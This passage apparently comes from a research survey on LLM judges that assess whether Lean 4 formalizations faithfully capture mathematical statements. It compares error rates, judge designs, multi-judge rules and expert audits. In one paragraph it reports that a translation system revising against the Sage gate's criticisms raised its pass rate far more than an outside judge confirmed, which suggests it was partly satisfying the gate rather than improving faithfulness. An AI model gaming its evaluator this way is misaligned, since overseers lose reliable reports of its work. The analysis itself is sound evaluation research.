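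*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 1,527 compiling formalizations: 1,321 from ProofNetVerif, 149 graduate-level ones from the human audit of Zhang and colleagues, and 57 synthetic ones. The judge was Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from 2026. It gave a readable verdict on 1,487 items and was correct on 84.5% of them. It rejected 87.2% of the unfaithful formalizations, so m is 12.8%. The published precision figures imply that it also rejected about 114 of roughly 579 faithful ones, so f is about 20%. About 61% of the items were unfaithful, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 61% accurate.

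A smaller model did about as well in the blog post *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful*. The test took at most five formalizations per exercise from ProofNetVerif, so that no exercise could dominate the result, and kept the 1,381 that compiled. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, also from 2026, answered each question 31 times, and the majority answer was used. It accepted 13.7% of the unfaithful formalizations and rejected 9.6% of the faithful ones. The prompt included search results from Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib, but these made little difference. Without them, the judge accepted 14.5% of the unfaithful formalizations. When it was also shown a trusted reference formalization, which is not available for newly formalized mathematics, it accepted 8.3%.

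Skill at proving theorems in Lean doesn't seem to be enough to judge faithfulness. In the same test, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 2025 model built to find proofs, accepted 32.9% of the unfaithful formalizations and rejected 39.1% of the faithful ones. These rates leave out about 60% of the items, because a single unreadable answer among an item's 31 made its vote invalid. The model is also much smaller than Qwen3.6-27B, so its size may matter as much as its training.

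A judge using a single prompt did far worse in *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The labelled items are formalizations of proof problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. With faithful as the positive class, the judge had 100% recall and 73% precision, so it rejected none of the faithful formalizations (f = 0). The accuracies reported for other methods on these items imply that roughly 55% of the formalizations were faithful, which means the judge accepted about 45% of the unfaithful ones (m ≈ 45%).

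As a safeguard, this judge accepted a formalization only if all four runs agreed. If the runs had erred independently, each would have had to accept about 82% of the unfaithful formalizations to produce an m of 45%. More likely, the model misread the same statements in the same way every time. The judge was probably also older than the Qwen models, since the translators that Yu, Zhong and colleagues tested include GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

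### Translating back into English

Back-translation, the design behind Herald's reported 97% on miniF2F, compares the original text with an English translation of the formalization. The comparison step doesn't use the Lean code, so its verdict depends on the translation. For example, if a subtraction of natural numbers is translated as "a − b", the English looks right but doesn't show that Lean returns 0 when b is larger. A faithful formalization written in an unusual way can also be judged unfaithful, because a literal translation may read like a different theorem.

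On the Gaokao formalizations, rejecting faithful statements was by far the more common error. Back-translation had a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%, so f is 50% and m is about 5%. Four runs again had to agree to accept a formalization, which inflates f. If the runs erred independently, the four together would reject half of the faithful formalizations even if each run rejected only 16%. The f of a single run therefore probably lies between 16% and 50%.

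The judge was also mostly stricter than the experts in the rescoring of miniF2F when each problem had one output. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, did the comparison in that rescoring.

### Grading each part of the statement

Yu, Zhong and colleagues propose a judge called LeanScorer, which makes two model calls. In the first, the model splits the informal statement into conditions and conclusions. In the second, it looks for the counterpart of each part in the Lean code and gives the pair one of three grades:

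- a match, if the two agree in content and structure
- a minor inconsistency, if they are equivalent but expressed differently
- a major inconsistency, if they differ mathematically or the Lean code omits the part.

Conditions in the Lean statement that have no counterpart in the text also count against the formalization. In one example, the task is to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, but the formalization assumes this as a hypothesis. Checking only whether each part of the text is formalized would miss this error.

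A formula known as a Sugeno integral combines the grades into a score between 0 and 1. A match is worth 1, a minor inconsistency 0.5 and a major one 0. To compute the score, sort the n grades from worst to best. For each grade, form the group that contains it and all the grades after it, and give the group the weight

(size of the group / n) × (1 − δh),

where h is the number of minor inconsistencies in the group, and δ is 0.1 if h is at most 1 and 0.2 otherwise. Take the smaller of this weight and the value of the worst grade in the group. The score is the largest number obtained in this way, and LeanScorer accepts the formalization if the score reaches 0.6.

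For example, one problem defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₖ₊₁ = 3aₖ + 1, and the task is to prove that a sum of reciprocals is less than 3/2. LeanScorer gives four grades: one for each of the two conditions, one for the conclusion, and one for a check that no condition is missing. Three are matches, worth 1 each. The conclusion gets a minor inconsistency, worth 0.5, because the Lean sum starts its index at 0 and shifts it by one. All four grades together have weight 0.9, but their lowest value is 0.5, so they give 0.5. The three matches have weight 3/4 and a lowest value of 1, so they give 0.75. The score is the larger result, 0.75, and the formalization passes.

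The formula is meant to reject any formalization with a major inconsistency, but the printed version does not. It gives three matches and one major inconsistency a score of 0.75, because the group of three matches leaves out the inconsistency. The software presumably applies the rejection rule separately.

With that veto and a threshold of 0.6, LeanScorer accepts a formalization if it has no major inconsistency and at least 60% of its grades are matches. This is because a group that contains a minor inconsistency can't score more than 0.5, so only exact matches can lift a formalization over the threshold. This rule explains why the F1 score stays at 0.92 when a minor inconsistency is worth anything from 0.1 to 0.5 and falls to 0.88 from 0.6 upward. It also explains why a plain average of the grades, with a threshold of 0.8, gave the same precision and recall, since the average tolerates the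 same share of minor inconsistencies. The separate grading is therefore the useful part of the design, and the fuzzy mathematics adds little.

LeanScorer's precision was 94% and its recall 89%, which gives an m of about 7% and an f of 11%. These figures come from a setting that tolerates minor inconsistencies, so it can accept a statement equivalent to the text. When Yu, Zhong and colleagues rejected every formalization with any inconsistency, in effect requiring a restatement of the text, m fell to about 2% but f rose to 40%.

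The 91% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the thresholds tried, apparently chosen on the same labelled items. The average over thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 was 85%. Zhang and colleagues also compared LeanScorer with a rule that requires two judges to agree, and Fyan uses a related audit that goes through a statement slot by slot.

### Trained critics

A trained critic takes the same input as a prompted judge, but its developers have fine-tuned it for this task. One such critic, CriticLean (2025), comes in versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues compared both versions with prompted models on CriticLean's own benchmark and on three other groups of labels. They took one prompt from ReForm, the project that also produced ConsistencyCheck. They wrote a second prompt with worked examples from MathAtlas and tuned it for GPT-5.2. The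 table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

| Judge | Released | Consistency-Check | CriticLean-Bench | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 2025 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 68 | 56 |
| CriticLean 32B | 2025 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 80 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ReForm prompt | 2025 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 76 | 61 |
| Qwen3 14B, ReForm prompt | 2025 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 70 | 57 |
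| Qwen3 14B, MathAtlas prompt | 2025 | 71.3 | 59.4 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2, MathAtlas prompt | 2025 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 86 | 80 |

Special training helped very little on the two older sets. With the ReForm prompt, the general model gpt-oss-120b was slightly better than CriticLean 32B, the larger CriticLean model, on ConsistencyCheck and slightly worse on CriticLeanBench. CriticLean 32B had a clear advantage only on the graduate-level statements of MA-Align, where it scored 75% against 61% for gpt-oss-120b. Its score there was still 11 points below its score on CriticLeanBench.

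GPT-5.2 partly shows the opposite pattern. It was 7 points worse than CriticLean 32B on CriticLeanBench, level with it on ConsistencyCheck, and about 5 points better on MA-Align. The MA-Align difference is 11 of 200 items, or about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. GPT-5.2 also had worked examples from the same source as the test, and Patel and colleagues suspect that this advantage explains part of the result.

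### Several criteria and repeated votes

Combining several verdicts can also improve a judge. If two judges with m = f = 10% err independently and a formalization passes only if both accept it, m falls to 1% and f rises to 19%. With three such judges and a majority vote, both rates fall to 2.8%. These gains depend on independent errors, and repeated answers from one model are far from independent. In the test with 31 votes, Qwen3.6-27B gave the same verdict all 31 times on 88.1% of the ProofNetVerif items, so more votes could change little.

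Asking a judge different questions may produce less similar mistakes than repeating the same question. *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) proposes an ensemble of language-model judges along these lines, which scores formalizations on several criteria. The gate in the Sage pipeline also scores several criteria, but uses a single model, Qwen3.6-27B. Hirtz and colleagues set a cutoff for each criterion, and a formalization must meet every cutoff to pass.

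| Criterion | Scale | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match in meaning | 0–4 | 4 |
| Missing components | 0–3 | at most 1 |
| Extra components | 0–4 | at most 1 |
| Wrong components | 0–2 | 0 |
| Closeness to the wording | 0–3 | at least 1 |
| Natural use of Lean and Mathlib | 0–4 | at least 3 |
| Depth of modelling | 0–4 | at least 3 |

Natural use of Lean is partly a matter of style. A formalization loses points if it spells out the inequality that defines a monotone function when it could use Mathlib's `Monotone`. Such a formalization can still be faithful, so this criterion may raise f. It is unclear whether the criterion raised f on the public labels, because Hirtz and colleagues list seven cutoffs but describe the gate they tested on those labels as "five-core".

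Their published scores give an m of 25% and an f of 9% on ConsistencyCheck, and an m of 8% and an f of 19% on ProofNetVerif. With a single prompt, the same model had an m of 14% and an f of 10% on a sample of ProofNetVerif. Accuracy on ProofNetVerif was almost the same, at 89% for the gate and about 88% for the single prompt. The extra criteria seem to have made the judge stricter without making it much more accurate, although the two tests used different selections of rows.

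The gate agreed with Lean annotators on only 71.1% of 45 deliberately difficult formalizations. Of these, 25 had subtle errors, 10 were faithful but didn't compile, 5 were clean, and 5 neither compiled nor made mathematical sense. If the annotators agreed with this classification, a judge that rejected everything would have reached 67% agreement. With only 45 items, the 95% interval for the gate's agreement runs from about 58% to 84%. The gate did better at ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between its scores for match in meaning and the annotators' average scores.

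### Error rates side by side

The table below converts the published scores to the same rates. The Gaokao figures are approximate because they depend on the estimated share of faithful items. The table omits CriticLean and GPT-5.2 because m and f can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

| Design and judge model | Label set | e | m | f | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, four runs agree (probably 2024–25) | Gaokao formalizations | 45% | 45% | 0% | 80% |
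| Back-translation, four runs agree (probably 2024–25) | Gaokao formalizations | 45% | 5% | 50% | 70% |
| LeanScorer (probably 2024–25) | Gaokao formalizations | 45% | 7% | 11% | 91% |
| Single prompt, Qwen3.5-122B (2026) | ProofPatch collection | 61% | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| Single prompt, 31 votes, Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | ProofNetVerif, compiling sample | 68% | 14% | 10% | 88% |
| Single prompt, 31 votes, Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | Mostly graduate-level textbook problems | 39% | 37% | 0% | 86% |
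| Sage gate, Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | ConsistencyCheck | 34% | 25% | 9% | 86% |
| Sage gate, Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | ProofNetVerif, all rows | 70% | 8% | 19% | 89% |

Only the first three rows compare designs on the same items, and LeanScorer clearly performs best among them. This doesn't show that LeanScorer also beats the newer judges further down, because they were tested on different formalizations and against different annotators' labels.

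Five of the eight accuracies lie between 85% and 89%, but m ranges from 8% to 37% for those five, so accuracy is almost no help in predicting how many misformalizations each of these judges accepts. The models are also ageing. Qwen3.8-27B, a successor to the judge used by Hirtz and colleagues, may be a better judge. They found that it was much better at writing formalizations, but they kept the older model for most experiments because the new one was slower.

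### Why the scores do not transfer

In the ProofPatch study, 90.5% of the judge's rejections on ProofNetVerif were correct, compared with only 40 of 78 on the graduate-level formalizations. The judge also wrongly rejected a larger share of faithful items (f) on the graduate-level set, so a smaller share of unfaithful items could not by itself explain the drop in precision. Of the 143 graduate-level items that received a verdict, at least 40 were unfaithful, so at most 103 were faithful. The judge wrongly rejected 38 of those, which makes f at least 37%. On ProofNetVerif, the published counts limit f to about 17%.

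One likely reason is that the reviewers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues also received outputs that other judge models had rejected. If one model rejects a faithful formalization, another may well reject it too, so a set that includes such cases will show more false rejections than a random sample of new outputs.

The labels may also be partly responsible. Three reviewers had scored each graduate-level item from 0 to 10. Che and colleagues labeled items averaging at least 8 as faithful and those averaging at most 5 as unfaithful, and excluded the rest. But the original rubric, from Zhang and colleagues, sets the passing score at 9, so some of the 38 rejections counted as wrong may be correct under that rubric.

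A different set of graduate-level problems produced the opposite error. *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful* reports labels by its author and another doctoral student for 158 compiling formalizations, mostly of graduate textbook problems. Qwen3.6-27B accepted every faithful formalization for which it gave a valid verdict, but also about 22 of the 59 unfaithful ones. Here, too, a score of 8 counted as faithful, but everything below 8 counted as unfaithful, including the near misses that the ProofPatch study left out. Including them probably raised m, because near misses are the easiest errors to accept. Harder mathematics doesn't by itself make a judge more likely to accept or to reject a formalization.

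Precision did not reflect this problem. From ProofNetVerif to the graduate-level set, m nearly tripled, yet the precision of acceptances rose from 76% to 81% because only 39% of the graduate-level items were unfaithful, compared with 68% of the ProofNetVerif sample. If 68% of the graduate-level items had been unfaithful and the judge's error rates on that set had stayed the same, precision would have been about 56%.

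The Sage gate's performance also varies between sets, although its cutoffs stayed fixed. It lets through a quarter of the unfaithful statements in ConsistencyCheck but only about a twelfth of those in ProofNetVerif. The human mistakes in ConsistencyCheck are often subtle ones that survived for years in published benchmarks, while many of the mistakes in ProofNetVerif come from weak translation models and are probably easier to see. The annotation could also matter because, according to Che and colleagues, the same person made both passes over ProofNetVerif.

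Prompts can also be tuned to a particular dataset, sometimes with much worse results on others. When Patel and colleagues replaced the ReForm prompt with their own, Qwen3 14B's score rose from 57% to 71% on MA-Align statements but fell from 82.4% to 59.4% on CriticLeanBench.

Worked examples in a prompt can change the criterion a judge applies. Hirtz and colleagues used a judge prompt from the Goedel-Prover-V2 project as an outside check on their translations. The prompt included an example of a formalization approved because it states the answer to the problem. Their own system had no access to the answers, so it usually formalized "find x" as a claim that a suitable x exists. The judge, Gemma4-31B from 2026, rejected 138 of these translations. Another model sorted the judge's explanations, and the missing answer was the main objection in 76.8% of them. Many of these rejections would be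 errors if the goal were to translate the question faithfully rather than to give a prover a finished theorem.

In MathAtlas, Patel and colleagues applied a judge to outputs unlike the ones on which they had tested it. They chose CriticLean 32B as their main judge because GPT-5.2 was expensive and proprietary. CriticLean accepted only 8.4% of the compiling statements from the Kimina autoformalizer. If it accepts faithful statements more often than unfaithful ones, it accepted at most 8.4% of Kimina's unfaithful statements. But it was wrong on 25% of the MA-Align statements. If it accepted an equally low share of the unfaithful statements in MA-Align, and about half of the statements were unfaithful, it must have rejected around 42% of the faithful ones. So either CriticLean rejects a large share of faithful graduate-level statements, or its error rates on Kimina's outputs are very different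 from those on MA-Align.

Error rates become even less reliable when a system revises its outputs until the judge accepts them. Hirtz and colleagues tested this on 300 competition problems, with informal solutions available to the translator. When the system revised using only Lean's error messages, 74.7% of its outputs compiled and passed the Sage gate, and 75.0% compiled and passed the outside judge. When it also used the gate's criticisms, the gate figure rose to 93.7%, but the outside judge figure rose only to 77.3%. Some of the revisions may have been real improvements that the outside judge missed. Many may only have made the formalization more likely to pass the gate, and a test on a fixed set of labelled statements can't detect that.

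## Blinded expert review of new formalizations

In ordinary use, a judge grades formalizations that nobody has labelled yet. To study that situation, Zhang and colleagues had translation systems write new formalizations, let language models grade them, and then asked people to review samples of the acceptances and the rejections. Their revised paper of October 2026 uses 227 graduate-level statements from four open textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, so there was no reference formalization to compare with.

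The first version of the paper used 400 statements, and its figures still circulate. For example, it reported that reviewers agreed with the judges on 87 of 97 formalizations in a random sample, while the revision reports 54 of 59. The revision's smaller set of statements still includes 18 that Zhang and colleagues list as false as the textbook gives them, lacking necessary context or using an undefined term.

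### The two-judge rule and the gap it measures

A formalization passes if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, separately grade it at least 9 out of 10. Both judges get the same prompt, which includes the informal statement, the Lean code and whether the code compiled. They are told not to be picky, to ignore the proof and to tolerate small differences in implementation, but to check the quantifiers, the main hypotheses and the kinds of objects involved. They may accept new definitions, but not empty placeholders, such as a difficult concept defined as `True`.

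The main system under test was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could get a draft from Herald, look up names in Mathlib, search the web and run Lean to see the error messages. It produced compiling formalizations for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), but only 131 of these (57.7% of all statements) passed the two-judge rule, a gap of 29.5 percentage points.

Without tools, GPT-5.2 had a gap of only 4 points because few of its formalizations compiled (54, of which 45 passed). With Lean's error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 passed. The number that compiled but failed therefore rose from 9 to 76. An agent can remove an error by fixing the code or by changing the theorem's meaning, and Lean accepts either.

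The gap depends only moderately on the passing grade. With a passing grade of 7, it would be 24.7 points, so about 56 of the 67 rejected formalizations would still fail. With a passing grade of 10, it would be 37.9 points.

All these numbers depend on the judges being right, and one of the judges is the model the agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people check the verdicts.

### Three audits

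The reviewers graded on the judges' scale, and where three people reviewed a formalization, the majority verdict became the expert label.

| Formalizations reviewed | Reviewers | Verdicts confirmed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the agent's acceptances | Reviewer 1 | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | 88.1–98.5% |
| All of the agent's compiling outputs that the rule rejected | Reviewers 2, 3 and 4 | 54 of 67 (80.6%) | 69.6–88.3% |
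| Aristotle's outputs for randomly chosen statements | Reviewers 2, 3 and 4 | 54 of 59 (91.5%) | 81.6–96.3% |

The audit of acceptances is the weakest of the three because it relies on one person, who probably wasn't blinded. In April, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reported that one Lean expert, who could see the judges' grades, reviewed 138 acceptances from the 400-statement set and rejected three. The first version of *Beyond Compilation* gives the same counts for Reviewer 1, and the revised audit seems to be the part of that review that still applies to the 227 statements. A reviewer who sees that two models gave a formalization 10 out of 10 may look less hard for a mistake. Reviewer 1 had also collected the benchmark's statements.

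Three reviewers, this time blinded, read all of the agent's formalizations that compiled but that the rule had rejected. The majority judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. The reviewers therefore confirmed 23.8 of the 29.5 points in the agent's gap, so most of the gap is real. The blinding was limited, however, because the batch contained only rejections. Anyone who knew how Zhang and colleagues had assembled it also knew the judges' verdict on each item. Including some acceptances would have solved this problem.

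The same three reviewers also scored the output of Aristotle, a Lean-based reasoning system from the company Harmonic, for 60 randomly chosen statements. One output was missing. On the other 59, the rule agreed with the majority of reviewers 54 times. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections (interval for rejections, 50% to 92%). Six of the rejected outputs hadn't compiled, and the reviewers confirmed only four of the other seven rejections.

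This is the only audit with a random mixture of acceptances and rejections, so it is the best source for an overall agreement rate. But the 91.5% agreement is weak evidence that the judges can find mistakes of meaning, because Aristotle made few of them. The reviewers considered 47 of the 53 compiling outputs faithful, so a rule that accepted exactly the outputs that compile would have agreed with them on 53 of 59, one fewer than the two judges did.

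Two of the 59 labels are also doubtful. One is for the exercise on the injective homomorphism, and it depends on whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated. If it does, agreement rises to 55. The other is for a formalization about series that both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted. A later check in Lean showed that this formalization assumes more than the textbook does, and correcting its label lowers agreement to 53.

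In both systems, the reviewers confirmed a larger share of acceptances than of rejections. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the rule is conservative. But both shares also depend on how many of the formalizations were faithful, so they can't show whether the rule is more prone to accept unfaithful formalizations or to reject faithful ones. The share of rejections that were confirmed is especially unstable, and it seems to have been far lower when newer models wrote the formalizations.

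### How far the reviewers agree with one another

All four reviewers have graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and all worked unpaid. Reviewers 3 and 4 are authors of the paper, and Reviewers 1 and 2 are outside volunteers. Reviewer 2 reported using no language model for the reviews, while Reviewers 3 and 4 each rated their use at 2 on a ten-point scale. Since the authors have two of the three votes in the blinded audits, they can decide a label by themselves.

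| Reviewer | Author | Confirmed the agent's rejections | Called Aristotle's outputs faithful | Agreed with the rule on Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 45 of 67 (67%) | 36 of 58 (62%) | 43 of 58 (74%) |
| 3 | yes | 49 of 67 (73%) | 51 of 59 (86%) | 52 of 59 (88%) |
| 4 | yes | 54 of 62 (87%) | 46 of 56 (82%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |

Reviewer 2 agreed with the judges least in both batches. Reviewer 2 was more lenient than the authors on the agent's rejected formalizations but stricter on Aristotle's, so a different passing standard can't fully explain the disagreement. The authors may understand their rubric better, or they may read formalizations more as the judges do. With only one outsider on the panel, we can't tell these explanations apart. Reviewer 4, who agreed with the judges most, left eight formalizations unscored. If those were the hard ones, skipping them raised that reviewer's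 agreement.

The paper's later analysis compares the reviewers directly on 69 compiling formalizations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, 64 from the agent and 5 from Aristotle. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 70 to 75% of them, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.12 and 0.27. When two reviewers agreed, the third agreed with them only 77 to 84% of the time. The three reviewers gave the exercise on matrix groups scores of 10, 5 and 2.

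These kappas are close to chance, partly because of how the items were selected. Most of the 69 are unfaithful, and each reviewer rejected most of them. Two reviewers assigning verdicts at random, at the rates in the table, would still agree on roughly 58 to 67% of the agent's rejected formalizations, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Rejected formalizations are probably also harder to judge than typical ones.

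The reviewers also disagreed about work the judges had accepted. All three reviewers scored 44 of the Aristotle outputs that both judges had accepted, and in 12 cases at least one reviewer gave a failing grade. On average, pairs of reviewers agreed about 82% of the time. The judges' 95.7% precision on acceptances is measured against the majority, so most of these dissents don't lower it. If a formalization counted as faithful only when every available reviewer passed it, the judges' precision would be 74%.

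Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose that each reviewer is wrong, independently of the others, on a share q of the formalizations. Two reviewers then agree with probability

(1 − q)² + q².

Agreement of 70 to 75% corresponds to a q of about 15 to 19%. A majority of three reviewers is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³,

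or about 6 to 9%. Under these assumptions, even a judge that never made a mistake would match the majority on only 91 to 94% of formalizations like these 69. Of the 67 verdicts in the audit of rejections, the majority would have got about four to six wrong. Lean has already exposed two such cases among the 13 rejections that the majority overturned. In both, the formal statement turned out to be false.

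Real reviewers don't err independently, and this can distort a judge's score in either direction. If two reviewers overlook the same Lean convention, the label is wrong, so a judge loses a point for catching the mistake and gains one for repeating it. The judges got credit this way for accepting the formalization about series. When a judge agrees with the majority more often than individual reviewers agree with one another, the agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is more accurate than they are or shares their most common mistakes.

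The reviewers' disagreement also affects comparisons between studies. A judge usually looks worse when scored against one person's labels than against a majority's, because all of that person's mistakes count against it. In the random sample, the two-judge rule's agreement rate would have been 74%, 88% or 95% if Zhang and colleagues had recruited only Reviewer 2, 3 or 4, respectively. That range is wider than the spread in accuracy among most of the judge designs tested on public label sets.

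### LeanScorer and simpler rules on the same sample

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Aristotle sample through LeanScorer, the judge that grades each condition and conclusion separately. They used the public version with the model DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the usual threshold. The table adds two simpler rules, whose results follow from the published counts. Every rule rejects the six outputs that didn't compile.

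| Rule | Agreement with majority | Acceptances confirmed | Rejections confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever compiles | 53 of 59 (90%) | 47 of 53 | 6 of 6 |
| LeanScorer | 45 of 59 (76%) | 36 of 39 | 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54 of 59 (92%) | 44 of 46 | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 56 of 59 (95%) | 46 of 48 | 10 of 11 |

LeanScorer rejected 11 of the 47 formalizations that the reviewers considered faithful, compared with 3 for the two-judge rule. It also accepted 3 unfaithful ones, compared with 2 for the two-judge rule. Both methods were right on 43 outputs and wrong on 3. On the other 13, the two-judge rule was right 11 times and LeanScorer twice. If either method were equally likely to be the right one on each of these 13, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

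The better design may not explain the result either. LeanScorer ran on a model from March 2025, while the other rule used GPT-5.2, which is newer and stronger. The reviewers also used the same scale and passing grade as GPT-5.2 and Gemini, whereas LeanScorer uses its own definition of a major inconsistency. Testing whether splitting a statement into parts helps would require running both designs on the same model.

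LeanScorer did worse here than on the Gaokao formalizations, rejecting 23% of the faithful formalizations compared with 11% before. Its method may suit school problems better. A Gaokao problem usually lists its conditions one by one, and the Lean version states them as separate hypotheses. In graduate mathematics, a single Lean type or library definition often includes several conditions, and a judge that looks for a counterpart to each phrase can miss them.

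### What a second or third judge adds

GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers slightly more often alone than together with Gemini. The difference is only two outputs, which Gemini rejected and the majority of reviewers considered faithful, but it is still unclear what the second judge is for.

Gemini, the second judge, almost never rejected a formalization that GPT-5.2 had accepted, although a second judge should catch unfaithful formalizations that the first accepts. Over 17 runs of different systems and tool settings, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 compiling formalizations, and Gemini accepted 1,309 of those (98.7%). Gemini also accepted 249 that GPT-5.2 rejected. The two-judge rule therefore almost always gives the same verdict as GPT-5.2 alone. For the agent, dropping Gemini would raise the number of acceptances from 131 to 134.

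Two perfect judges would accept exactly the same formalizations, so a large overlap is a problem only if the judges also accept the same unfaithful ones. The audits suggest that they often do. Among 72 of the agent's formalizations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, Reviewer 1 found three unfaithful, or about 4%. If Gemini's errors were unrelated to GPT-5.2's and it caught 80% of unfaithful formalizations, it would have rejected more than 3% of what GPT-5.2 accepted, plus some faithful formalizations by mistake. It rejected 1.3% in total, and it accepted all three formalizations that Reviewer 1 found unfaithful.

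When Gemini overruled GPT-5.2, it was usually wrong by the reviewers' standard. It did so on three of the agent's formalizations and two of Aristotle's, and a majority of the reviewers considered four of these five faithful. One of the four formalizes the claim that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. GPT-5.2 gave it a 9, Gemini gave it a 5, and all four reviewers gave it a 9 or a 10.

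Requiring Gemini's approval as well as GPT-5.2's adds little because Gemini is the more lenient judge. For example, Gemini gave the formalization about matrix groups a 10, and GPT-5.2 gave it a 6. Gemini accepted 27 of the agent's 64 compiling formalizations that GPT-5.2 rejected. The reviewers considered only 11 of the 64 faithful, so at least 16 of Gemini's 27 acceptances were wrong by their labels.

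The April paper had already described this pattern. Zhang and colleagues took it as support for the combined verdict, which they called a conservative lower bound on faithfulness. But agreement between two judges does not rule out unfaithful formalizations that both accept. *FormalScience* (2026) found a similar pattern with two other models. When a 7-billion-parameter model accepted a formalization written by GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini also accepted it in 91 to 100% of cases. The weaker model was the stricter judge there, so strictness alone does not show that a model judges well.

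Models from different companies often make the same mistakes on other tasks as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. To express the overlap in their errors, Kohli used the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

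k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Two judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.4 votes. Nobody has published the corresponding correlation for GPT-5.2 and Gemini on Lean statements, and judging formalizations may differ from judging everyday sentences, where people themselves often disagree.

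Zhang and colleagues also tried a third judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 5, with the same prompt and passing grade. It gave a usable verdict on 195 of the agent's 198 compiling formalizations and agreed with the two-judge rule on 174 of them (89.2%), including 120 of the 131 acceptances and 54 of the 64 rejections. Over all eight combinations of tools, agreement was 87.4%. These figures suggest that the measured gap isn't specific to GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but they measure only how often models agree with each other.

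Sonnet is also a doubtful candidate for a further veto. It would remove 11 of the agent's 131 acceptances. If the error rate Reviewer 1 found holds for all 131, only about six are unfaithful, so even if Sonnet caught all of them, around half of the 11 it removed would be faithful.

A check that doesn't rely on another model's judgment can add a different kind of evidence. An earlier revision of the paper compared 42 accepted formalizations that an expert had also confirmed with other accepted formalizations of the same statements, which the agent had produced under different tool settings. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the equivalence checker BEq and obtained Lean proofs of equivalence for 116 of the 189 pairs. In 49 of those 116 pairs, the two formalizations differed only superficially, so the more informative result is that 67 of the other 140 pairs were proved equivalent. In each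 of these 67 pairs, the second formalization is logically equivalent to one that the expert confirmed. If the expert was wrong, both are unfaithful. The search did not establish whether the formalizations in the remaining 73 pairs are equivalent.

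## Whether judges err toward acceptance

A judge errs toward acceptance if the rate at which it passes unfaithful formalizations (m) is higher than the rate at which it fails faithful ones (f). Published results differ on whether judges do this. In *Mathesis*, Yu and colleagues tested a single-prompt judge, and all of its mistakes were accepting unfaithful formalizations. Zhang and colleagues call their two-judge rule conservative, and when GPT-5.2 judged formalizations from two much newer translation models, nearly all of its rejections looked mistaken on review. Whether a judge appears to err toward acceptance depends on which formalizations are in the denominator, which criterion the labels follow, which system wrote the formalizations, and what grade counts as a pass.

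### Wrong acceptances and accepted errors

In the April review of 138 accepted formalizations, the expert gave exactly the judges' grade to 115 and a failing grade to three. Zhang and colleagues note that the judges had overrated all three. This was inevitable, because a wrong verdict in a sample of acceptances can only be a false acceptance, just as one in a sample of rejections can only be a false rejection. The share of acceptances that were wrong is 3/138. We can't calculate m from this sample, because its denominator is all the unfaithful formalizations, including those the judges rejected.

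The sample of Aristotle's outputs contains both kinds of verdict, so it gives both rates. These are the counts for the 53 outputs that compiled:

| | Majority: faithful | Majority: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two judges accept** | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| **At least one rejects** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | 47 | 6 | 53 |

The rule accepts 2 of the 6 unfaithful outputs (m = 33%) and rejects 3 of the 47 faithful ones (f = 6%), so on these figures it is about five times as likely to err on an unfaithful output as on a faithful one. Only 2 of its 46 acceptances are wrong, about 4%, but that share is low mainly because few of the outputs are unfaithful.

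Six unfaithful outputs are too few to rely on. The 95% interval for m runs from about 10% to 70%, and the interval for f from 2% to 17%. A judge with equal error rates, m = f = 10%, would accept two or more of the six about 11% of the time, so the sample can't rule out a judge with no lean.

The two doubtful labels in this sample also affect m. It falls to 1 of 5 (20%) if the output about the injective homomorphism counts as faithful, and rises to 3 of 7 (43%) if the formalization about series counts as unfaithful. If both labels change, m stays at 2 of 6 (33%).

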